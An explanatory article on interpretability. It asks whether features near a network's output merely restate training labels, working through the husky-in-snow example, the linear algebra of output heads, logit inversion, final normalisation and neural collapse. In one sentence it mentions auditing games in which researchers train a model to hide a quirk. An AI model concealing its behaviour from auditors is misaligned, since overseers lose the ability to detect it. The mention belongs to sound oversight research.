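# Are features near the output just restatements of the training labels?

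## What does it mean for a feature to restate a training label?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer below and computes a new list, its activations. Engineers train the network by giving it many examples, each paired with a target, and adjusting its weights until its outputs match the targets. Because the last layers feed straight into the output, they might hold little besides a copy of the target.

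The suspicion that features near the output only restate the training labels matters to anyone who has to judge whether a model will behave well on untested inputs. Outputs alone are a weak guide to that. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models with identical outputs may run very different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. This is why overseers want to look inside a model. But if the last layers only repeat the labels, an overseer who inspects them learns what the output already showed, and may mistake it for independent confirmation.

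### From the input to a score

The activations that the last step reads form the *final state*, a vector *h* that often has hundreds or thousands of entries. The last step itself is a linear map called the *head*. It has one row of weights *w*ₖ for each possible answer *k*, and it computes a raw score for that answer, the *logit*:

*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

Here *b*ₖ is a constant. The network makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(*z*ₖ). If the only answers are "dog", with a logit of 2, and "wolf", with a logit of 3, then "wolf" gets a probability of about 73%.

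The *supervision signal*, which is what training rewards the network for matching, determines what the head scores. An image classifier learns from class labels, which people usually assign to the images. A language model learns from text, and its target at each position is the token (a word or a piece of one) that comes next. Most current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The model's head, called the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

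A *reward model* learns from human preferences. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to give each response a single score that agrees with their picks. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying such models, describes their head as one weight vector rather than a matrix. Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)), where *r* is the score. Developers use the finished reward model to train other models.

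### Features, and how researchers find them

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in a layer's activations. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) separates this direction from a number that measures how strongly the feature is present in a given input. The term is also used more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits among the things called features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns against confusing a representation inside the network with what it represents. For example, "snow feature" can mean either a direction inside the network or snow itself.

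Four tools come up again and again in this research.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the property can be read from that layer, but the network may not use it.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Nobody has to choose in advance which properties to look for, so an SAE can find unexpected features. People or other models then name the directions based on the inputs that activate them most.

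*Attribution* divides an output among the components that contributed to it. At the head, this is simple arithmetic because a logit is a sum. Further back in the network, attribution usually relies on gradients, which approximate the effect of small changes.

*Patching* means replacing a component's activity with a reference value, usually its activity on a different input, and measuring how the output changes. Unlike probing, which only observes the network, patching is an experiment on it.

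### The suspicion in current research

Researchers already distinguish a model's last layers from its earlier ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that the abstract concepts readable in the middle layers fade towards the end, where the activations mostly reflect what the model is about to write. In one example, a prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Words related to introspection ranked near the top of the readout until the final few layers, where the predicted next token replaced them. Barez and colleagues describe late activations as "increasingly task-specific".

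The belief also influences which layers researchers study. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) uses layer 19 of a 32-layer Llama model, mainly because it was the only layer with a public SAE. But the paper also defends the choice by contrasting the abstract content of middle-to-late layers with the next-token signals of final ones.

Some evidence supports the idea that the last layers just restate the labels. In image classifiers, training can pull the final states of all examples with the same label towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. In language models, the logit lens, which applies the head to an earlier layer, gives its most readable results late in the network. But the idea combines at least three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

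### A husky in the snow

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell dogs from wolves. In its training photos, most wolves stand in snow and most dogs don't, but the exceptions include a husky in snow labeled "dog". Given a new, similar photo of a husky in snow, the classifier outputs "wolf". An overseer inspects the late layers and finds two active features, "wolf" and "snow".

The "wolf" feature restates the classifier's output but not the correct label, because the animal isn't a wolf. The "snow" feature restates neither, since the classifier has no "snow" class. If the network relied on the "snow" feature, that feature explains the error.

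A feature is *label-determined* if the training label fixes its value. The husky in snow and a dachshund on a sofa both carry the label "dog", so a label-determined feature must take the same value on both. The "snow" feature takes different values on them, so it isn't label-determined.

A feature is *output-aligned* if its direction acts directly on the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Adding an amount *a* of a direction *v* to the final state changes the logit of answer *k* by *a*(*w*ₖ · *v*). If this raises the "wolf" logit relative to the "dog" logit, the direction is aligned with "wolf". Suppose the margin of 1 between the two logits above is the sum of 0.3 from the "wolf" direction, 1.2 from the "snow" direction and −0.5 from everything else. Without the "snow" contribution, the margin would be −0.2, the probability of "wolf" would fall from 73% to about 45%, and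 the model would answer "dog". Here "snow" is output-aligned, and it is still the most useful thing in the final state for an overseer to know about.

A feature is *redundant for oversight* if knowing it doesn't improve the overseer's estimate of the property they care about once they have seen the output. Whether a feature is redundant therefore depends on the property. Suppose a classifier labels a husky in snow as a wolf. The "wolf" feature is redundant for an overseer who wants to know what the classifier answered, but the "snow" feature probably isn't redundant for one who wants to know whether it will make the same mistake on the next husky in snow. Redundancy also depends on how much of the output the overseer sees, because the full list of logits contains more information than the top answer alone.

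A feature can even be label-determined and still be worth finding. The husky case adapts an experiment in which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 hand-picked photos. Every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The label determined whether a training photo had snow, so a snow feature would have been label-determined on that set. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

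Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten test predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that marked the image regions behind each prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students could already see the snow in the photos, so they learned from the explanations what the classifier relied on. However, the experiment isn't evidence about late layers, because the classifier took its inputs from an early layer of a larger network and the explanations came from changing the image rather than from reading activations.

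Models that nobody deliberately broke also rely on cues like this. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) shows images that contain only a misleading cue for a class, not the class itself, and four classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection still assign them that class. *SpurLens* (2025) lists snow as a spurious cue for "dog sled" in models that handle both images and text, including Llama 3.2. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) traced how concepts inside vision transformers feed into one another, and used the result to find shortcuts without being told what to look for.

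### A new photo has no training label

The new husky photo was never in the training set, so it has no training label for a feature to restate. It does have a true class, which the overseer may or may not know, and the model produces an output for it. There is also no label when a language model writes a new sentence, because no source text supplies the correct next token, or when a reward model scores a response that nobody has compared with another. When a model runs on new inputs like these, a feature can therefore at most restate the output.

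On training data, it is hard to tell whether a feature follows the label or the classifier's output, because a well-trained classifier gets nearly all of its training photos right. The label and output differ when the classifier makes an error, and an overseer's job is to catch those errors.

### What would count as evidence

If labels determine late features, those features shouldn't vary among examples that share a label, so a probe trained only on "dog" photos should do no better than chance at telling snowy ones from the rest. A probe that succeeds on held-out photos counts against the claim. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran a similar test in *What shapes feature representations?* They trained classifiers on artificial images to recognise shape, texture or colour, with the other two properties unrelated to the label, and then probed the upper layers. Training made the target property easier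 to decode and the other two harder. Probes could still decode the other two better than chance, so the labels had not determined everything in those layers.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that some properties could already be read from the upper layers of untrained networks, so a successful probe doesn't show that training put the property there. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet, one of their two architectures, favoured colour. Shape became harder to read from some layers than it had been before training, so a property can match the label exactly and still be only weakly represented.

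Misleading cues can survive to the end of a network. *SpurAudio* (2026) measured how much accuracy sound classifiers lose when the usual link between a sound and its background no longer holds. In one small network, the loss was between 5% and 10% at every layer and was largest, about 10%, in the final embedding.

Output alignment is easier to check, since one can multiply a feature's direction by the head's weights, or add the direction to the activations and see how the output changes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models on how well they match the tokens they activate on and how well they match the tokens they promote. In the last third of the layers, the first score falls to near zero and the second rises sharply. This is good evidence that many late features are output-aligned, but it doesn't show whether they are label-determined, because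 the promoted token may be the wrong one. A feature that changes a lot between inputs but gets almost no weight from the head would be evidence against alignment.

Testing whether a feature is redundant requires comparing it with what the overseer already has. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a suitable method. One probe gets the baseline information plus a constant filler, another gets the same baseline plus the activations, and the difference between their scores estimates what the activations add. Here, the baseline should be the model's output. If adding the final state doesn't help to predict the property of interest, that is evidence that the state is redundant, at least for that kind of probe.

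A high score can mean very little without a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) revisits published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A simple classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 92% to 98%. Probes for whether a statement is true beat their baseline by much more. After training on number comparisons, they reached 97% on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier using only the wording was at chance. Garg's baselines use the input rather than the output, so the test is different, but scores for features near the output also need a baseline.

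The most direct test is whether access to a model's internals improves someone's predictions of its behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that read activations, SAEs among them. None of the tools improved the predictions. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to hide a quirk and others try to uncover it. The study tested whole tools on ordinary behaviour rather than last layers specifically, but its result suggests that features near the output could be redundant.

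Part of the reason is that the tools' outputs almost never linked the concept that the edit targeted to the behaviour in question, though they almost always described both. For one tool, which describes activations in plain language, the descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. In the husky example, an overseer who reads "snow" and "wolf" off the late layers can likewise see that the two features are active together, but can only guess whether the first produced the second.

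Patching can settle it by replacing the "snow" activity with its value from a photo taken on grass and checking whether the prediction changes from "wolf" to "dog". This may also need to be done at an earlier layer, since snow could have fed into the "wolf" feature before the final state, and attribution at the head would then understate its role. The choice of replacement also matters, and *LIMEtree* (2020) casts doubt on the original snow explanation for this reason. The method behind that explanation blanks out regions of the picture and measures how the prediction changes, but filling a snowy region with its average colour gives an off-white patch that still looks like snow.

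## How much of the last layer can the output reveal?

Because the head is linear, it can map different final states to the same logits. When it does, the final state may contain information that nobody could recover from the output.

### Different states, same output

A classifier with two classes might have a final state of three numbers. If the rows of its head are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and its constants are zero, the logits are the first two entries of the state. The states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) then both have logits 2 and 1, and the state (3, 2, 5) has logits 3 and 2. All three states give class one a probability of 0.73.

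The first two states give the same logits because no logit depends on the third entry. More generally, without the constants, the head is *z* = *Wh*, where the rows of *W* are the vectors *w*ₖ. If *Wv* = 0 for a direction *v*, adding any multiple of *v* to *h* leaves every logit unchanged. The set of all such directions is the null space of *W*.

The state (3, 2, 5) gives the same probabilities for a different reason. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exp(*z*ₖ) by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax converts logits to probabilities. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits.

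So the probabilities depend on only one direction out of three, the first entry minus the second. If this were the husky classifier and the third entry held its "snow" feature, that entry could change from 5 to −5 without affecting the output. An overseer who saw the change would learn something about the photo, but would not learn from this layer why the classifier answered "wolf".

During training, the label doesn't directly move the final state along these directions either. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the final state is *W*ᵀ(*p* − *y*), where *p* lists the model's probabilities and *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. This is a weighted sum of the rows of *W*, so it has no component in the null space. Updates to earlier layers can still move the state along these directions as a side effect.

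### Counting the visible directions

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and *K* classes give *K* − 1 independent differences. The probabilities can therefore depend on at most *K* − 1 directions of the final state, or on every direction if the state has fewer than *K* − 1 entries. A reward model has no softmax, so each score it outputs can depend on one direction.

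| Model | Width of final state | Numbers in the output | Visible directions, at most | Hidden directions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 10 classes | 512 | 10 | 9 | 503 |
| Reward model, one score | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 4,095 |
| Language model | 4,096 | 100,000 | 4,096 | 0 |

These counts depend on the size of the output relative to the state, so they can differ between models of the same family. *reward-lens* also covers ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 separate objectives before combining them. Together, those scores reveal up to 19 directions of the state. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a paper on detecting an image classifier's confident mistakes, uses a classifier with 1,000 classes and a final state of width 768. If the head of such a classifier has full rank, no direction of the state maps to zero, so the logits preserve all the information in the state.

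But the same paper points out that a common confidence score, the highest class probability, still reduces all 1,000 logits to a single number. Information can be lost in the head and also in whatever summary of the logits the overseer looks at. *What do your logits know?* (2026) measured the second loss in models that take images as input. Probes on the top two final-layer logits recovered little about the scene. With a modest number of additional logits, the probes could often predict, significantly above chance, details the model hadn't been asked about, such as the number or colour of background objects.

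### The softmax bottleneck

A language model has far more logits than dimensions in its final state, so its head limits which outputs are possible but hides little of that state. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) discusses a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, whose logits always lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. Someone who has mapped that subspace can use 4,096 of the probabilities to calculate the rest.

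This restriction is called the softmax bottleneck, and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai et al., 2017) was the first paper to state it formally. The true log-probabilities of every next token can be written as a table with one row for each possible context. If the table's rank (its number of linearly independent rows) is greater than *d* + 1, where *d* is the width of the final state, no choice of weights lets the model match every row. Yang and colleagues argued that the table for natural language has a very high rank, but they couldn't prove it.

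The bottleneck is much weaker for the top token. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a final state with only two dimensions can give the correct next token its right probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary. Suppose the tokens' rows are arranged in a circle. A state that points at one row gives that token the highest logit, and longer rows widen its lead. A final state used only to pick the next token could therefore have just two dimensions, while models use thousands.

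Training may not find such a compact solution. Godey and Artzi trained a model of width 576 on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats a single symbol. With a large enough vocabulary, the model did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the gradient, which has one entry per token at the logits and is compressed to the width of the state as it passes back through the head. In five families of language models, the gradient lost 95% to 99% of its norm there. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, tested this explanation by restricting only the gradient that enters the transformer and leaving the logits unchanged. Those experiments did not establish that the normal loss at the head is harmful, and Murugan notes that the part of the gradient that never reaches the state still trains the head. Either way,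 the layers below the head receive only a compressed version of the label's signal.

### Recovering the state from the logits

Since the head of a language model hides so little, one can run it backwards. For any two tokens *i* and *j*,

log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ⱼ = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *h*

Each such difference is one linear equation in the entries of *h*, and *d* independent equations determine *h*. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* to compress a full list of probabilities into *d* numbers without loss. They took 100 more tokens than the minimum, probably because some tokens have nearly dependent rows.

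The method only works if *W* has close to full rank. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by collecting the logits for many prompts and counting the independent directions they spanned. The count was within one of the model's width for five of six open models, including LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the count was 757 out of 768.

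Someone who has the weights can solve for *h* itself. An outsider who sees only the log-probabilities can recover *h* up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how to narrow that matrix down to an orthogonal one (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). Even without that step, the outsider can train a linear probe, because the probe can learn its weights in any coordinates.

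If *h* is a linear function of the log-probabilities, every linear probe on *h* is also a linear probe on the log-probabilities. The final state of such a language model therefore can't add anything in the conditional probing test described earlier when the baseline is the full output, except where rounding has destroyed some of that output.

### Recovering the prompt

The output also contains a lot of information about the preceding text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) swapped one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage for a synonym and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Far from the swapped word, the probabilities of likely tokens barely changed, but those of unlikely tokens still differed. They then trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from a single list of next-token probabilities. For Llama 2 7B, it recovered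 27% of held-out prompts exactly. On two sets of prompts from other sources, the figure fell to about 11% and 6%, so some of the success probably came from knowing what typical prompts look like. Nazir and colleagues later used the probabilities from many generation steps and recovered 51% of prompts exactly for Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely lead to different final states, so in principle the final state loses no information about the prompt. For any two prompts, the distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give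 the two prompts different states. Random initialisation then avoids the set where the distance is zero, and gradient descent never moves the weights into it.

They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions in its own sets of prompts, even after rounding activations to 8 bits. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from final states to output distributions, with the caveat that real models calculate with finite precision.

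The theorem holds for a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a model has learned any particular feature. It also doesn't give a practical way to recover the prompt from a single state. The algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructs prompts perfectly in their tests, but it needs the states at every token position. An overseer usually has the prompt already, but a trained model's state might add a property that the model has computed, in a form that a simple probe can read.

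### Directions with little effect on the logits

Even when *W* has full rank, some directions in the final state can show up more clearly in the output than others. The singular value decomposition of *W* gives perpendicular directions *v*ᵢ in the final state, each with a singular value σᵢ. Moving the state one unit along *v*ᵢ moves the list of logits a distance of σᵢ. A direction is null if its singular value is exactly zero, and hidden in practice if its singular value is small.

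*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". In Llama 2 13B, which has a width of 5,120, that is 256 directions. If one of them had a singular value of 0.01, moving the final state one unit along it would change the model's 32,000 logits by a root mean square of about 0.00006. Rounding the logits to three decimal places would usually hide this change, but someone with access to the final state would see the full one-unit move.

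A small effect per unit doesn't make these directions unimportant, since the state may move a long way along them. Cancedda linked them mainly to how attention heads dispose of surplus attention. More recently, *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) infers a model's reliance on its context from the dark directions, and *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that the directions with the least effect per unit have a disproportionate influence on the model's predictions.

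### What the final normalisation changes

So far the final state has been the vector that the head reads. In nearly all current language models, that vector is a rescaled copy of the residual stream. The most common method, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries:

RMSNorm(*x*) = *x* / √(ε + mean(*x*²))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and most models then multiply each entry by a learned weight. The division removes the length of *x*, so doubling the whole residual stream leaves the output practically unchanged. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes one more direction. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that the logits of such a model must lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, because the normalised states all lie on a sphere.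 The paper also gives the formula for recovering the normalised state from log-probabilities, but no formula can recover the length of *x*, because the head never receives it.

Normalisation can also make a hidden direction partly visible. If we apply RMSNorm before the head in the three-number example, the stream (2, 1, 0) now gives class one a probability of 0.68, and (2, 1, 5) gives it 0.58. The third entry still has no weight in the head, but it makes the vector longer, so RMSNorm shrinks the other two entries and brings the logits closer together. The third entry can therefore lower the model's confidence without changing which class comes first. Its sign remains hidden, because (2, 1, −5) also gives 0.58.

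*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that work this way in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Their output weights are large and point almost entirely into about a dozen directions where *W* has singular values near zero, probably the same directions that Carlini and colleagues found missing. The team fixed six of these neurons at their average activity, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding its scale constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the neurons' effect on the loss, which didn't happen for 100 randomly chosen neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%.

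Multiplying a feature's direction by the head's weights would have missed all of this, so that test of output alignment needs a second check with the normalisation running. A reward model with a final normalisation needs the same check. Its score depends on one direction of the final state, but a feature at right angles to that direction can still shrink the variable part of the score by increasing the residual stream's norm.

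### The output is not the label

In a training text, the next word after both "She poured the tea into the" and "They won the league and the" might be "cup", so the two phrases would share a label. But a good model should also assign a reasonable probability to "mug" after the first phrase and to "title" after the second. The output distribution is computed from the final state, so these different distributions must come from different final states, which means the label alone can't determine the final state.

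A language model's final state can therefore be equivalent to its output distribution and still hold far more information than the label. Specifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, while a final state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits. The final state is redundant in principle for an overseer who can record every logit precisely, but not for most people, who see only the chosen token or the probabilities of a few top candidates.

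We can conclude much less from the algebra about the 10-class classifier and the single-score reward model. They have at least 503 and 4,095 hidden directions, respectively, but the algebra doesn't determine whether those directions contain any information. Training might have removed all variation there among examples with the same label, as complete neural collapse would, or it might have left detailed information about the input that never affects the output. Finding out which happened requires experiments on trained models.

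## Do image classifiers' final features collapse onto their class labels?

On its training photos, the 10-class classifier may end up with almost no information in its 503 hidden directions. The cause would be neural collapse, in which the final states of each class converge toward a single point if training continues long after the classifier has stopped making mistakes. Neural collapse is the strongest evidence that late features restate the labels. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes it from "model collapse", an unrelated failure of generative models trained on generated data.

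### What happened in 480 networks

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) first described the effect in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. For each of the 21 pairings of network family and dataset, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates (480 networks in all) and kept the network with the lowest test error. Every class had the same number of training images.

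Training lasted 300 or 350 passes through the data. Papyan and colleagues call the part after the network gets practically every training image right the terminal phase. The error can't fall any further then, but the loss can, because the network can still push the probability of the correct class closer to 1. During this phase they saw four things happen together:

- NC1, variability collapse: the final states of each class converge to their mean.
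- NC2, convergence to a simplex: the class means, measured from the average of them all, become equally long and spread out at equal angles.
- NC3, self-duality: each class's row of the head comes to point the same way as that class's mean.
- NC4, nearest class centre: the network's answer becomes whichever class has the mean nearest to the final state.

NC1 is the claim that the label determines the final state. NC3 concerns output alignment: the directions that separate the classes match the directions the head uses. NC3 and NC4 add less evidence than they seem to, because Papyan and colleagues proved that both follow if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly and the head is the best one for the resulting states.

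Real networks only approach this end point. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a matter of degree, with signs that appear before the terminal phase of training and gradually strengthen during it.

### Measuring the spread within a class

Measuring NC1 requires two covariance matrices. Let *μ*ₖ be the mean final state of class *k* and *μ* the mean over all classes.

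Σ_W = average over training images of (*h* − *μ*ₖ)(*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over classes of (*μ*ₖ − *μ*)(*μ*ₖ − *μ*)ᵀ

The within-class covariance Σ_W describes how far images stray from the mean of their own class, and the between-class covariance Σ_B describes how far apart the class means are. Papyan and colleagues combined them into one number:

NC1 measure = trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / *K*

The † marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others. Suppose the final state is a single number, with two "dog" photos at 0.9 and 1.1 and two "wolf" photos at −0.9 and −1.1. Then Σ_W is 0.01, Σ_B is 1 and the measure is 0.005. If the dogs move to 0.99 and 1.01 and the wolves to −0.99 and −1.01, the measure drops to 0.00005. Multiplying every state by ten doesn't change the measure, because it compares the spread within classes to the gap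 between them.

This measure can be zero even when the features carry information beyond the class label. Add a second entry to the state for snow, so that the dogs sit at (1, 5) and (1, −5) and the wolves at (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). The class means differ only in the first entry, so the pseudoinverse ignores the second, and the measure is exactly zero. But the second entry still distinguishes the snowy photos from the others without error. Under NC3, the directions that the measure ignores are the same ones that don't affect the head's output. A value near zero is therefore good evidence that the features have collapsed in the directions that do affect the output, but no evidence about the other 503.

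A stricter measure divides the total within-class variance by the total between-class variance, trace(Σ_W) / trace(Σ_B). In the snow example it would be 25. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, used this kind of ratio and confirmed collapse on the training images in most of their experiments, but there were exceptions, such as VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which kept noticeable variation within each class. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that even tiny remaining variation within a class can have structure.

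### Why the angles are equal

The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, and a short calculation gives its angle. Draw an arrow of length 1 from the overall mean towards each of the *K* class means. Because the means are equally far from their own average, the arrows sum to zero, and so does the squared length of that sum. If every pair of arrows has the same cosine *c*,

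0 = *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c*, so *c* = −1/(*K* − 1)

No arrangement can spread the arrows further, because the average cosine can't go below this value without making a squared length negative. With 3 classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120°, so the class means form an equilateral triangle. With 10 classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4°. The points then need nine dimensions, which is also the number of directions visible in a 10-class classifier's output.

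Because the angles between class means are equal, the means don't show which classes resemble each other. In a fully collapsed classifier, "wolf" is exactly as far from "husky" as from "fire engine". The head doesn't need to learn anything about the classes either. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) fixed the head as a simplex before training and trained only the rest of the network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was about the same as with a learned head. In separate runs, they reduced the width of the final state to the number of classes, again with little effect on accuracy.

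### A model with no images in it

The usual explanation for collapse comes from a simplified model that Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed. The unconstrained features model drops every layer below the head. Each training image gets its own final state, which the optimiser may place anywhere it likes. In the version that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the optimiser minimises

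average of loss(*Wh*ᵢ + *b*, *y*ᵢ) + (λ_H/2) Σ‖*h*ᵢ‖² + penalties on *W* and *b*

where *y*ᵢ is the label of image *i*. The λ_H term penalises long final states. It stands in for weight decay, the penalty on large weights that training normally includes.

In this model, the proof of NC1 takes only a few lines. With the head fixed, let *h̄* be the mean of the *n* final states of one class.

1. The cross-entropy loss for class *k* is −(*w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ) + log Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h* + *b*ⱼ). Its first part is linear in *h* and its second part is convex, so the whole is convex. The loss at the mean is therefore no greater than the mean of the losses, and moving all *n* states to *h̄* can't raise the total loss.
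2. The squared lengths satisfy Σ‖*h*ᵢ‖² = *n*‖*h̄*‖² + Σ‖*h*ᵢ − *h̄*‖². The same move therefore lowers the penalty by (λ_H/2) Σ‖*h*ᵢ − *h̄*‖², which is more than zero unless the states were already identical.

So any solution in which two images of a class have different final states can be improved, and at the minimum of the loss, all images of a class have the same final state.

The penalty removes information that the loss alone could leave in the features indefinitely. Take the states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) from the earlier example of a head that ignores the third entry. Both give the same logits as their mean, (2, 1, 0), so replacing either with the mean leaves the loss unchanged. But each has a squared length of 30, against 5 for the mean. Any information in a direction the head ignores increases the penalty without reducing the loss, so the optimiser removes it.

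The symmetric arrangement is harder to prove. Zhu and colleagues proved that, when classes are equally large and the final state is at least as wide as the number of classes, the class means form a simplex and line up with the head at every global minimum. They also showed that if the state is wider than the number of classes, the model has no other local minima where an optimiser could get stuck.

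This result shows that the usual loss and a norm penalty favour collapse, whatever the images look like. It doesn't show that a real network will get there, because the formula leaves out the images. In the model, a husky in the snow and a dachshund on a sofa differ only in their index number, and only the label can determine where their states go. In a real network, the two photos start out as very different pixels, and the earlier layers have to bring them together. Zhu and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that very large networks can approximate almost any function. They also trained ResNet18 with the penalty on the final states and the head instead of on all the weights. It collapsed much as it did with ordinary weight decay, and reached 77.9% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.4% for ordinary weight decay.

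### Putting the images back

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether collapse depends on the content of the images. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one, so that a photo of a ship might be labelled "frog", and trained fully connected networks and ResNet18s of various widths. The large networks memorised the random labels, and their final states collapsed. Wider networks made fewer training errors and collapsed more tightly.

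Nothing visible in the photos could have produced these groups, so the labels must have. This clearly shows that training labels can determine final states on the training set. The experiment used the measure with the blind spot, so the result covers only the directions that measure can detect. A collapsed final layer also doesn't show that a classifier is good, because a network trained on random labels can have one and still do no better than guess on new photos.

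Theorists have since tried to derive collapse with the input included. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal argument for a network with only two linear layers, *W*₁ and *W*₂. If *X* lists the inputs and *Y* the labels, a perfect fit means *XW*₁*W*₂ = *Y*. *Y* has rank *K*, so *W*₂ must too. When training starts from small weights, *W*₁ᵀ*W*₁ stays close to *W*₂*W*₂ᵀ throughout, which gives *W*₁ the same rank. The final states *XW*₁ then fill only *K* dimensions, however wide the layer is, and each class gets one direction. But image classifiers aren't linear, so the argument gives an intuition for their collapse more than it explains it.

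Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) give the most general result so far in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They analyze the whole network with the real training data, and prove that the best possible weights give approximately collapsed final states. The approximation gets tighter as the network gets deeper. For ResNets, the data need only contain no identical training images and have equally large classes.

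Depth matters because a deeper network can move a final state with a smaller sum of squared weights. Suppose a network has to turn the number 1 into *e*², about 7.4, and each layer multiplies its input by 1 + *x*, where *x* is the layer's weight. With *L* layers, *x* needs to be about 2/*L*, so the sum of the squared weights is *L*(2/*L*)² = 4/*L*, or 0.4 for 10 layers and 0.04 for 100. Súkeník and colleagues extend this to whole images by constructing a network that moves the training images one at a time, each along its own path to the ideal position. As depth grows, the sum of squared weights needed for all this movement goes to zero. The network can then place its states almost as freely as the unconstrained features model assumes, which answers much of the criticism of that model.

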